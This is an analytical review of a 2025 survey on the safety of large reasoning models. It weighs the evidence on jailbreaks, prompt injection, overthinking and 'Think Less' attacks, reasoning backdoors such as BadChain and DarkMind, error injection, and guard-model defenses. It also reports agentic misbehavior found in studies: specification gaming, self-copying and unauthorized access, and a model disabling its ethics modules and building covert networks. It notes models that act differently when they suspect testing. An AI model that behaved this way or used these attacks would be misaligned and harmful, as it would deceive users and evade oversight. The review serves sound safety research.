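# "Safety in Large Reasoning Models: A Survey" (Wang et al., 2025): its taxonomy, its evidence and its open problems

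## What the survey is and how it sorts the field

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learns to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for good attempts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. They beat ordinary chat models at mathematics and programming, and researchers soon asked whether they were also safer, or easier to misuse. Cheng Wang, Yue Liu and colleagues surveyed this research up to April 2025 in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They sorted the literature into risks in ordinary use, attacks, and defenses, then drew two conclusions and named three open problems.

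### Reasoning models and the measures of their safety

Before reasoning models existed, people got language models to reason in writing by prompting them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yanbo Wang, Yongcan Yu and colleagues, 2025), a second survey by a different team, describes doing this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or by adding "Let's think step by step". It writes the result as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and its context C and produces intermediate text T, followed by an answer A. T is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought or the thinking, and a reasoning model produces it without being asked.

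The two kinds of model barely differ in structure. Developers start from an existing language model (DeepSeek-V3, in the case of DeepSeek-R1) and train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, the model writes several traces, each with its own answer. A simple rule then gives each trace a reward, usually 1 or 0, based on whether the final number matches or the program passes its tests. Yanbo Wang and colleagues call this a verifiable reward. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that earned the reward. An older alternative is the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning.

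This kind of reward depends only on the answer A, so a correct answer gets the same reward even if the trace T rambles, repeats itself or contains material the developer would never want a user to read. Other training has to make the trace safe.

Developers can also make a reasoning model more cheaply by training an existing model on the traces of a strong one. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired output, and it produces a distilled model. Many safety studies use distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 because they are open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the parameters and anyone can run, read and retrain them.

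Most of the studies report either a safety rate or an attack success rate. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model responds in a way that a judge rates as safe. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. Often the attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. If a study tries each request once and uses the same judge for both rates, they add up to 100%. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 jailbreak prompts safely has a safety rate of 80% and an attack success rate of 20%. The rates need not add up to 100% if the attacker can try again, because a study can then count a request as a success if any one attempt works.

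Neither number means much without the over-refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests because they look harmful, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect safety rate. Results also depend on how responses are judged. Some researchers search them for stock refusal phrases, while others have another language model judge them. Yanbo Wang and colleagues add that current benchmarks use a narrow set of related attacks, so attack success rates are often very high or very low, and that results can change with the wording of the prompt and the model's randomness setting.

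### The taxonomy

Cheng Wang and five colleagues posted the first version of the survey on 24 April 2025. By the third version, posted on 24 May, there were twelve authors, and the wording had changed from "a comprehensive survey" to "the first comprehensive survey". The final version was published in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, the companion volume of a large conference on language processing, on pages 3468 to 3482, but its timeline still stops in April 2025. Six of the twelve authors work at the National University of Singapore. The others are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Hong Kong Baptist University, Nanyang Technological University and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi-1.5 is one of the survey's examples of a reasoning model.

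The table gives the whole taxonomy. The last column counts the works that the authors list under each heading.

| Branch | Class | Subclass | What it covers | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harmful requests | – | The model helps a user who plainly asks for something dangerous | 3 |
| Risks | Agentic misbehavior | – | A model that acts on its own cheats, deceives or seeks power to reach a goal | 5 |
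| Risks | Languages | – | The model is less safe in some languages than in others | 3 |
| Risks | Images | – | Models that reason about images as well as text give unsafe responses | 1 |
| Attacks | Reasoning length | Overthinking | A decoy problem makes the model spend far more computation than the task needs | 2 |
| Attacks | Reasoning length | Underthinking | A prompt makes the model cut its reasoning short and answer wrongly | 1 |
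| Attacks | Answer correctness | Reasoning-based backdoors | A hidden trigger turns the reasoning toward a wrong answer | 4 |
| Attacks | Answer correctness | Error injection | False results in the trace lead to a wrong answer | 1 |
| Attacks | Prompt injection | – | Instructions in the input override those of the developer or user | 2 |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks | Prompt-based | A reworded request, for example in the past tense, gets past the refusal | 3 |
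| Attacks | Jailbreaks | Multi-turn | A series of innocent-looking messages leads to forbidden content | 3 |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks | Reasoning exploitation | A puzzle or a forged piece of reasoning carries the request past the refusal | 2 |
| Defenses | Safety alignment | Safe reasoning data | Researchers collect example traces that end in a safe response | 3 |
| Defenses | Safety alignment | Supervised fine-tuning | Developers train the model on such examples | 4 |
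| Defenses | Safety alignment | Reinforcement learning | Developers reward reasoning that takes safety rules into account | 4 |
| Defenses | Inference-time | More reasoning | The model spends more computation before it answers | 1 |
| Defenses | Inference-time | Safe decoding | The operator shortens, lengthens or steers the trace as the model writes it | 2 |
| Defenses | Guard models | Classifier-based | A separate model labels inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe | 6 |
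| Defenses | Guard models | Reasoning-based | A separate model reasons about the text before it labels it | 3 |

That makes 53 places, which 45 different papers fill. One paper, by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, takes up four of them.

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. In the third version, Cheng Wang and colleagues define the risks as what goes wrong when nobody is deliberately trying to exploit the model. Yet they list a study of cyberattacks on medical AI agents under agentic misbehavior, and some of their evidence on languages consists of attack success rates. They say they sort attacks by the attacker's aim, and most of the classes name one: to waste or cut short the model's computation, to get a wrong answer, or to get forbidden content. Prompt injection, however, is a method that can serve any of these aims. This is probably why Nerd Sniping, a trick that traps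 a model in unproductive thinking, appears under both overthinking and prompt injection. CNSafe, a test of DeepSeek models in Chinese and English, and SafeMLRM, a test of models that reason about images, each appear once as a risk and once as a jailbreak.

Some placements in the survey's diagram are odd. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. The diagram lists the paper *Safety Tax* among the fine-tuning methods whose resulting loss it measures, though the text correctly cites it as evidence of that loss. The survey lists R2D, a defense that makes a model label each step of its reasoning as safe or unsafe, under reinforcement learning, whereas Yanbo Wang and colleagues describe it as supervised fine-tuning with an additional training objective. On harmful requests, the text relies most on a safety assessment of DeepSeek-R1 by Zhou and colleagues,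 which the diagram shows only under prompt injection. Anyone who uses the diagram as an index to the literature should also read the text.

There is a larger gap between the second branch and the third. Nearly all the defenses are designed to stop harmful content. No entry deals specifically with backdoors, although the survey lists four ways to plant one. For attacks that cut the reasoning short, its only suggestion is that an operator could watch for unusually low computation.

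### Two conclusions and three open problems

Cheng Wang and colleagues conclude, first, that visible reasoning is a new attack surface, because an attacker can tamper with the intermediate steps as well as with the question. Stated this generally, the claim nearly follows from the definition, since a model that writes intermediate text gives an attacker more text to work on. How much this matters is an empirical question, and the survey contains evidence on both sides. Wang and colleagues write that explicit reasoning makes these models easier to exploit than standard ones, but they also report that more reasoning made models harder to attack. They do not try to reconcile the two.

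The survey's second conclusion is that checking only final answers is not enough, because a trace can contain harmful material even when the answer looks safe. This conclusion is more specific than the first and easier to test. *Chain of Risk*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses it directly by scoring the traces and answers of 15 models on the same scale. The practical implications depend partly on who can read the trace, since harmful text is a harm in itself when users see it but at most a warning sign when the developer hides the trace.

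The survey describes each open problem in a sentence or two. It calls for standard benchmarks for weaknesses specific to multi-step reasoning; *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2026), with 30 tasks and 26 models, is one later attempt. It also calls for separate tests for medicine, finance and law, with expert-reviewed cases, and for interactive tools that let experts inspect and correct a reasoning trace. The survey's third version titles this last item "Human-in-the-Loop Alignment and Interpretability", and the published version drops the final two words. The shorter title fits better because interpretability usually means finding out what goes on inside a model, and the survey proposes only reading and editing what the model writes.

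### What kind of evidence it is

The survey is a narrative review. The authors ran no experiments of their own, and they do not state how they searched for papers, what they included or excluded, or how much they trust each study. They describe most studies in one sentence, whatever the study's size. The counts in the table therefore measure how much research the authors had found by April 2025, and are weak evidence of how serious a danger is or how well a defense works. The survey reports "a consistent finding across studies" that the unsafe responses of reasoning models tend to be more detailed and harmful, but cites no study for it.

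Some of the work the survey covers is not about reasoning models. BadChain, the oldest of the backdoors, and three of the guard models date from before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Wang et al. argue that existing guard models can protect reasoning models too, since the inputs and outputs have a similar format. That is plausible, but the argument rests on that similarity, and they go on to say that classifiers are of limited use on reasoning text.

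Four of the 45 papers are by the survey's own authors, which is not many and is normal in a young field. Yue Liu is the first author of GuardReasoner, a guard model, and Junfeng Fang is the first author of SafeMLRM. Yufei He and Bryan Hooi co-wrote InstrumentalEval, a test of power-seeking behavior, and Hooi also co-wrote the paper under error injection. The overlap matters more in the classes for image risks and error injection, because each contains only one paper and one of the survey's authors worked on it.

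Wang et al. state other limitations. They expect new research to make their taxonomy outdated, and they warn that because they relied on published academic papers, they may have missed what companies know about the safety of their own models. Both points are fair. The models they discuss most, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, belong to the first generation of large reasoning models.

### Other surveys

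Yanbo Wang and colleagues cover papers up to 30 June 2025 and a wider range of topics. Besides safety and robustness, they review hallucination (plausible statements that are false), fairness, privacy and the faithfulness of reasoning, meaning whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the most serious omission in the earlier survey. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, and when the model changes its answer to follow the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. Often it doesn't. Reasoning models mention the hint more often than ordinary models, but not reliably. Cheng Wang and colleagues propose that experts inspect and correct traces, but those traces may leave out the real cause of the answer.

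The later survey is also more open about conflicting results. It notes that the safety ranking of two models can reverse from one dataset to the next, and it does not conclude that reasoning makes a model safer. Benchmarks are the only request it shares with the earlier survey. It also calls for standard measures of faithfulness and research into why safety training works.

Later surveys mostly cover one part of the subject. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), on models that combine images and text, repeats Cheng Wang and colleagues' four classes of attack unchanged. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) review only backdoors that work through reasoning, and include the defenses missing from the earlier taxonomy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines causes. It, too, reports that reasoning models are no safer than the models they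 came from, and it cites evidence that they have the necessary safety knowledge but fail to use it while reasoning. *Safety at Scale*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025, last revised in April 2026), is broader and covers large models of every kind, including image generators and agents.

Cheng Wang and colleagues did not test their taxonomy. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), by contrast, defines nine kinds of unsafe reasoning and checks its scheme by annotating 4,155 reasoning chains with it.

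The two general surveys of 2025 sometimes disagree on what a study found. Both cite a figure of 21.7% from the same tests of DeepSeek models with CNSafe. Cheng Wang and colleagues describe it as the average gap in attack success between English and Chinese, while Yanbo Wang and colleagues describe it as the average gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The two descriptions probably can't both be right, and a reader would have to check the original study to find out which one is.

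## Graded tests of models in ordinary use

Most of the survey's evidence about risks in ordinary use comes from experiments in which researchers give a model harmful requests, or a simulated task in which it could misbehave, and a judge grades what the model writes. The judge is usually another language model that follows written criteria, because few teams can read thousands of responses. People then check a sample, or only the responses that the judge flagged. These experiments can show that a model gives dangerous help. Showing that reasoning is the cause is harder, because it requires a second model that differs only in reasoning, and such pairs are rare.

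### Five models and their counterparts

The survey relies most on the assessment by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first. They also compared R1-70b, a distilled model that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama 3.3, with Llama 3.3 itself. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini without a counterpart.

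The largest dataset, AirBench, has 5,694 harmful prompts in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. Three smaller sets come from a cybersecurity test suite. The first contains requests for help with 377 cyberattack techniques, and the second has 500 prompts meant to get the model to write or run malicious code. The third has 200 cases in which the model has to trick a simulated victim into giving up sensitive information over a conversation. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Two more sets contain jailbreaks and prompt injections.

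GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, judged the responses. On AirBench, the cyberattack set and the code set, it counted a response as safe if nothing in it would help with the malicious request. The table gives the safety rates in percent, and its last column gives the over-refusal rate on XSTest, including partial refusals.

| Model | Reasons first | AirBench | Cyberattacks | Code | Phishing | Over-refusal |
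|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 7.2 |

Neither pair shows that reasoning in itself makes a model less safe. R1 is about 13 points safer than V3 on AirBench, but 7 points less safe on cyberattacks and 33 points less safe on code. Results also varied within the code test. R1 complied with 59% of the social-engineering prompts, against 6% for V3, but with fewer of the prompts about breaking out of a software container (36%, against 46% for V3).

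R1-70b looks like a clearer case, since it scored below Llama 3.3 on all four tests, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning lowered its scores. Earlier research found that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to, so training Llama 3.3 on long answers of some other kind might have lowered its scores too. o3-mini, which also reasons, was by far the safest of the five, though it also refused a few more harmless prompts. OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it makes its models safe, but differences in safety training probably matter more here than whether a model reasons.

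Zhou and colleagues also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were by how much they would help someone with the malicious request. For AirBench, they used two reward models, which score the quality of responses, to rate helpfulness on the prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. Both reasoning models scored higher than their counterparts. In the phishing conversations, Llama 3.3 graded each attacker's persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 against 2.17 for V3, and R1-70b averaged 1.96 against 1.61 for Llama 3.3.

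It makes sense that a more capable model would also be better at giving harmful help, but the AirBench half of the evidence is weaker than it looks. R1's answers were more detailed and more neatly structured, and reward models may score such answers higher even when those qualities don't make a plan for a crime any better.

### The tests of o3-mini

*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that a team from two Spanish universities ran before the model's release, under an OpenAI program for outside testers. The team used its own tool, ASTRAL, in which a language model writes harmful prompts in every combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. They ran 10,080 prompts and confirmed 87 unsafe responses, a rate of 0.9%. The survey gives the 87 without the total, which makes the result sound worse than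 it is. The survey also says the study confirms Zhou and colleagues' findings about the gap between DeepSeek's models and o3-mini, but the study did not test a DeepSeek model.

The low rate partly reflects OpenAI's filters. OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted all of these as safe. Among the other 5,589, the rate was 1.6%. The true rate may be higher, because GPT-3.5 graded the responses first and the team read only those it marked as unsafe or uncertain.

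The same team then ran 1,260 of the prompts on a DeepSeek model. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports 151 unsafe responses (12.0%) from DeepSeek's model and 15 (1.2%) from o3-mini. OpenAI's filter again blocked many of the prompts (565), while DeepSeek's model had no such filter. The survey attributes the result to DeepSeek-R1, but the team tested the distilled 70b version because the full R1 was too large for their hardware. Zhou and colleagues had used the same distilled version.

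Both tests included the distilled model and o3-mini, which allows a rough check on how much the results depend on the test. The distilled model gave safe responses to 88% of ASTRAL's prompts and 46% of AirBench's, while o3-mini gave safe responses to 99% and 70%. O3-mini was safer on both tests, which gives the ranking some support, but each model's rate differed widely between tests.

This comparison may also explain the categories named in the survey's unsourced claim that unsafe answers from reasoning models are more harmful, "particularly in categories like financial crime, terrorism, and violence". Arrieta and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model gave the most unsafe responses on financial and property crime, followed by violence and then terrorism. But they counted unsafe responses without measuring how harmful each one was. The survey seems to have combined this count with Zhou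 and colleagues' harmfulness scores.

### Languages

The two general surveys disagree about the figure of 21.7%, and the original study confirms the reading given by Cheng Wang and colleagues. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built CNSafe's 3,100 test cases from a Chinese government standard for generative AI. Attack success was on average 21.7 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese. The gap between R1 and V3 was larger, at 31.25 points in the paper's results and 30.4 in its introduction.

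The average doesn't show how much the two models differ. R1 gave unsafe responses to about 62% of the English prompts and 22% of the Chinese ones, while V3's rates were about 13% and 9%. Cheng Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over from one language to another. That could be true of R1, but there is little sign of it in V3's results. R1 was less safe than V3 in both languages on CNSafe, the reverse of their order on AirBench. The two tests define harm differently, and one of CNSafe's main categories is violation of "core socialist values".

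The survey's other two language studies did not test a reasoning model in more than one language, so they cannot show that language makes a difference for such models. Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*, had ten people try to provoke biased or unsafe responses by hand. They succeeded in 31.7% of Spanish conversations with R1 and 29.5% of those with o3-mini. The R1 figure is based on only 60 conversations because DeepSeek's servers were often overloaded, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. The study tested only Salamandra, a small Spanish model that is not a reasoning model, in two languages. It failed in 67.5% of conversations in Basque and 43.1% in Spanish.

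Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested R1 and V3 only in Chinese, and R1 did worse than V3 on one task and better on the other. On multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, R1 was right 71.4% of the time and V3 84.2%. When asked risky questions directly, R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%, and the study classed none of R1's responses as harmful. The survey says that R1 failed to reject harmful prompts adequately. R1 did refuse fewer than the best model in the study, which refused 77.7%, but the survey does not indicate that R1 refused more than V3.

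### Images

The survey has one source on models that reason about images as well as text. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models with the four ordinary models they were made from. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 5 for harm, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The abstract reports a 37.44% increase in attack success, but the body of the paper gives success rates of 59.5% for the reasoning models and 28.2% for the others, a difference of 31.3 points.

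Much of the loss of safety shows up on plain requests. On one of the paper's two datasets, R1-Onevision's average harm rating was 3.6 for plain text requests, against 1.5 for its base model. With images designed as jailbreaks, the gap was smaller (4.2 against 3.6) because the base model was already doing badly. One model, Mulberry-Llama, was slightly safer than its base model on plain requests, though less safe under jailbreaks. The 25-fold increase for illegal activity cited in the abstract is for R1-Onevision alone, and the increase across all five models was 3.8-fold.

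*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, confirms the direction of the result but makes the cause less clear. It ran five benchmarks on 13 models in the published version and 11 in the preprint. Seven of the preprint's models have a base model for comparison, and their attack success rates on three jailbreak benchmarks were on average 11.5 points higher than those of their base models. Three of the seven come from the same base, Llama 3.2 Vision, and their average increases were about 9, 15 and 30 points. Another model, MM-Eureka, barely changed. If learning to reason caused the increases by itself, they should be more alike, so the details of the training must matter a great deal.

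The other two benchmarks test whether a model identifies a danger that is clear only from the picture and text together. The changes on these were smaller on average and included both gains and losses. On one, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 10.9 points higher than its base model, apparently because it used its reasoning to look for risks, while R1-Onevision scored 12.6 points lower than its base model.

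### Traces and answers

The survey's second conclusion, that checking final answers is not enough, rests largely on a study by Zhou and colleagues. They had GPT-4o grade the traces of R1 and R1-70b by the same criteria as the answers, on AirBench, the cyberattack and code sets, and the jailbreaks. The traces were less safe than the answers in every comparison, by 2 to 14 percentage points. The smallest gaps were on cyberattacks, where R1's answers had a safety rate of 7.4% and its traces 4.8%. The largest gap was on jailbreaks, where the rates were 33.2% and 18.9%. However, the attack success rate that the same paper reports for R1 implies a safety rate of 26% for the answers on jailbreaks.

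Zhou and colleagues describe two ways an unsafe trace can precede a safe answer. Sometimes the trace works through the harmful details and identifies the problem at the end, and the model then refuses. For example, R1's trace covered phishing and attacks through suppliers before the model declined a request for ways to infiltrate the United Nations' networks. In other cases the trace identifies the risk early and looks for a harmless version of the task, while including some related general information.

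*Chain of Risk* (May 2026) confirms the direction on a larger scale, testing 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored every trace and answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). On average, the traces scored worse than the answers for all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points. The paper notes that serious cases are rare and that most prompts produced little harm in either the trace or the answer, which brings the averages closer together.

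The counts of serious cases are mixed, however. For three of the models, the paper lists how many traces and answers were seriously unsafe on two further sets of prompts, before the researchers applied a defense. In four of the six comparisons, more answers than traces were seriously unsafe. One distilled model, for instance, had 425 unsafe answers and 336 unsafe traces.

Lou and colleagues found the same reversal in models that work with images. On a benchmark that hides the harmful request in a picture of text, they sorted the outputs of five models by whether the trace and the answer were safe. In all five, a safe trace with an unsafe answer was more common (29% to 47% of cases) than an unsafe trace with a safe answer (4% to 14%). Checking only the traces of these models would therefore miss more unsafe outputs than checking only the answers. The survey's conclusion still holds, because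 some harmful traces end in safe answers, but whether traces are often less safe than answers, as it observes, depends on the model and the test.

### Agents in simulated tasks

The survey's strongest language is about agents, models that take a series of actions toward a goal. Wang and colleagues report that Bondarenko and colleagues found that o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 frequently engaged in specification gaming, or getting around the rules of a task when following them seems unlikely to succeed. The benchmark InstrumentalEval, built by He and colleagues, tests for behavior that would serve almost any goal, such as a model copying itself or gaining access to systems without permission. They found more of this behavior in o1 and similar models than in models trained mainly on human feedback.

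The other three studies simulate particular situations. Xu and colleagues put agents under heavy pressure and saw some take catastrophic actions, and models that reasoned better were often more likely to do so. Qiu and colleagues attacked medical agents and found DeepSeek-R1 highly susceptible to false information. Barkur and colleagues had R1 control a simulated robot, and R1 disabled its ethics modules and set up covert networks.

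The survey gives no rate for any of the five behaviors, so a reader cannot tell whether each appeared in most runs or in a few. It also gives little detail about the prompts, which matter a lot because R1 was controlling a simulated robot, and a model that writes a dramatic story about a robot may be following the genre of the prompt. The behavior is still worth knowing about because people connect models to real tools, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do with them.

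Test awareness has also become a bigger problem since the survey appeared. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or may play along with an artificial scenario. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Such remarks make a good score weaker evidence of safe behavior in real use, though they do not prove that the model changed its behavior.

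### Progress toward standard benchmarks

RT-LRM, the benchmark in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, has nine tasks on truthfulness, ten on safety and eleven on efficiency. Many of these tasks interfere with the model's reasoning or use jailbreaks, so they go beyond ordinary use. GPT-4o graded the safety tasks, and its grades agreed well with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms).

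The benchmark's main advantage is that it compares 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. The researchers conclude that reasoning models are generally less trustworthy. In the safety tests, attacks succeeded more often against nine of the reasoning models than against their counterparts, less often against two and equally often against one. On average, the attack success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the reasoning models. It was 48.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 37.1% for DeepSeek-V3. However, most of the counterparts are base models rather than finished chat models, so the pairs differ in much more than reasoning.

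One comparison avoids this problem because it uses a single model, Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Its attack success rate was 56.1% with reasoning and 53.8% without, a small difference. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing reasoning itself, but it covers only one model and doesn't show how training for reasoning affected that model's safety in either mode. Still, more comparisons like this would do more to answer the survey's question than another ranking of unrelated models.

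RT-LRM and *Chain of Risk* do not yet provide a common standard because they use different judges and scales, so their scores are not comparable. According to its paper, RT-LRM also does not fully cover reasoning across text and images, long-term planning or realistic multi-step tasks.

Neither benchmark provides the expert-reviewed tests for medicine, finance and law that the survey also called for. RT-LRM includes economic crime and copyright violations, and *Chain of Risk* has principles on medical misinformation, financial fraud and legal compliance, but general-purpose language models do the grading. Earlier studies show why this is a problem. In *SafeMLRM*, GPT-4o-mini gave the ordinary models' responses to plain requests for financial advice an average harm rating of about 4 out of 5, far above the same models' ratings for physical harm. Ying and colleagues did not score one of CNSafe's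 five categories, on services with high security requirements, because neither a language model nor their human graders had the expertise to judge the answers.

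## Experiments that attack the reasoning

In an attack experiment, researchers interfere with a model to find ways to make it fail. A high success rate proves that a weakness exists, but it is weak evidence of how often people exploit the weakness or how much damage they do, because the researchers choose the target, the task and the number of attempts. What the attacker has to control also matters. Anyone can type a question, and many people can edit a web page that a model might read, but few can tamper with training data.

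### Too much reasoning, or too little

The length of a reasoning trace depends on the input, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the trace costs money. An attacker who can lengthen the trace can therefore increase the cost of a service or slow it down.

As evidence of this weakness, Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models write up to 70 times more tokens than necessary. The figure comes from *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which tests for inefficiency and involves no attacker. Its 150 questions look complicated but need only a short reply, often that the question has no answer. In one, a recipe splits 80 mL of milk equally between frosting and glaze, yet uses 70 mL in the frosting. A distilled model noticed the contradiction early but still wrote more than 29,000 tokens.

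"Necessary" here means the number of tokens GPT-4o used. When the researchers added instructions on how to handle such questions, the reasoning models used only 2 to 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. The survey also says that reasoning models often did worse than simpler ones. R1 scored zero in four of the five categories in the main results, but those results cover only the first 1,000 tokens, which penalizes long reasoning. With instructions and no token limit, R1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4o on average.

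*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found similar waste across 53 models. On basic mathematics, reasoning models used about 6,780 tokens on average, compared with 378 for standard models, and were less accurate. Here too, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut accuracy from 72% to 44%.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) turned the inefficiency into an attack. The attacker plants an unrelated, laborious problem in a page or document that an application retrieves, and the model works through it before answering the user. The attacker must be able to query the target model or a similar one, but does not need the target's parameters or the user's question. In tests on nine models, the largest increase in reasoning was 46-fold, for o1 on a set of reading questions, all of which it still answered correctly.

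The relative increase in reasoning tokens depends heavily on how many the model normally uses. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on each of the five tasks. The increase ranged from 6-fold to 46-fold mainly because o1 normally used only about 160 tokens on the reading questions but 1,300 on a set of murder mysteries. R1 used at most about twice its usual number on three of the tasks.

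The survey's other example of overthinking, Nerd Sniping, is closer to a hypothesis. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues noticed that attacks on OpenAI's o1 models succeeded more often when the models reasoned for far longer than usual. They suggested that an attacker could provoke such episodes, and their automated attacker sometimes found something similar by chance, but they did not build and test a dedicated attack.

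The "Think Less" attack tries to cut a model's reasoning short, because the o1 models were easier to fool when they reasoned only briefly. The attacker controls part of the prompt. In tests, the attack worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview. The survey mentions only the o1-mini result.

### Wrong answers

A reasoning model builds each step on the previous ones, so an early false step can lead to a wrong answer. The four backdoor attacks in the survey exploit this in different ways and require very different kinds of access.

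*BadChain* (2024) requires the attacker to control the prompt, including the worked examples that show the model how to reason. It was tested on four models, none of them large reasoning models, with average success rates of 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

In *DarkMind*, by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), the attacker is the developer of a customized chatbot, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store. The developer hides instructions in the chatbot's setup, and the trigger can appear in the model's own reasoning, so nobody has to alter the user's question. Guo and colleagues report success rates above 93.8% on o1. A dishonest developer could mislead users without a backdoor, but with this one the chatbot answers correctly until the trigger appears, which gives users time to start trusting it.

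Wang and colleagues describe the other two more briefly. ShadowCoT manipulates a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. BoT makes a model skip its reasoning and give a wrong answer, so it could equally count as an attack on reasoning length. The later *BadThink* (2025) also fits more than one of the survey's categories, because it is a backdoor, planted during training, that makes the model reason for much longer while still answering correctly.

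The survey concludes that better reasoning makes models more susceptible to backdoors. *BadChain* draws the same conclusion from its four models, but those models differ in many ways besides reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a model has to be capable enough to follow the corrupted examples before they can mislead it.

The evidence on altered results is thinner. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took traces that R1 had written, changed digits in the calculated results, and gave them to models as their own earlier thinking. They scored each response as

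r = D / (2D − C),

where D is the number of changed digits and C is the number of those false digits that reappear in the model's output. With one changed digit, the score is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it does not.

The researchers tried this on randomly generated arithmetic and on six word problems. On the word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and the Chinese model Doubao adopted the false digit every time (a score of 1.00), o1 did so about a third of the time (an average of 0.67), and o3-mini never did (0.50). On plain arithmetic, every model was vulnerable to some degree, though models were better at catching errors when more digits were wrong. R1 sometimes stopped reasoning and gave no answer. The survey reports this, but not the size of the test or how well o3-mini did on the word problems.

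Attacks of this kind can change the types of errors that appear in the trace. *Beyond Content Safety* compared the errors in attacked traces with those in ordinary failed solutions to competition mathematics. Loops, drift from the goal and premature conclusions together made up at most 1.7% of the ordinary errors. Under BadChain, drift accounted for 60.8% of the errors. Under OverThink, 74.5% were misreadings of the problem, so an operator who looked only for loops would miss most of the errors.

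### Prompt injection

A prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions, and in an indirect one, the model reads them in a document or web page. Wang et al. suggest that a reasoning trace gives attackers more places to redirect the model. Their main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran 251 injection cases and 810 jailbreak prompts on the same five models as in their other tests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

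| Model | Reasons first | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 26.5 | 61.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 34.7 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 15.8 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 33.7 | 58.2 | 74.6 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 7.7 | 43.6 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues write that Zhou and colleagues found reasoning models "particularly vulnerable to direct prompt injections". Zhou and colleagues meant that reasoning models do worse than other models on direct injections. The phrase is naturally read as saying that direct injections work better than indirect ones on reasoning models, but the table shows the reverse for all three reasoning models tested. The difference from other models is clear for R1-70b, whose rate on direct injections is more than double that of Llama 3.3. But the gap between R1 and V3 is only 8 points, and o3-mini, which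 is also a reasoning model, has the lowest rate of all.

The models in each pair perform almost equally on indirect injections. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 55 indirect cases, so one case shifts the rate by nearly two points.

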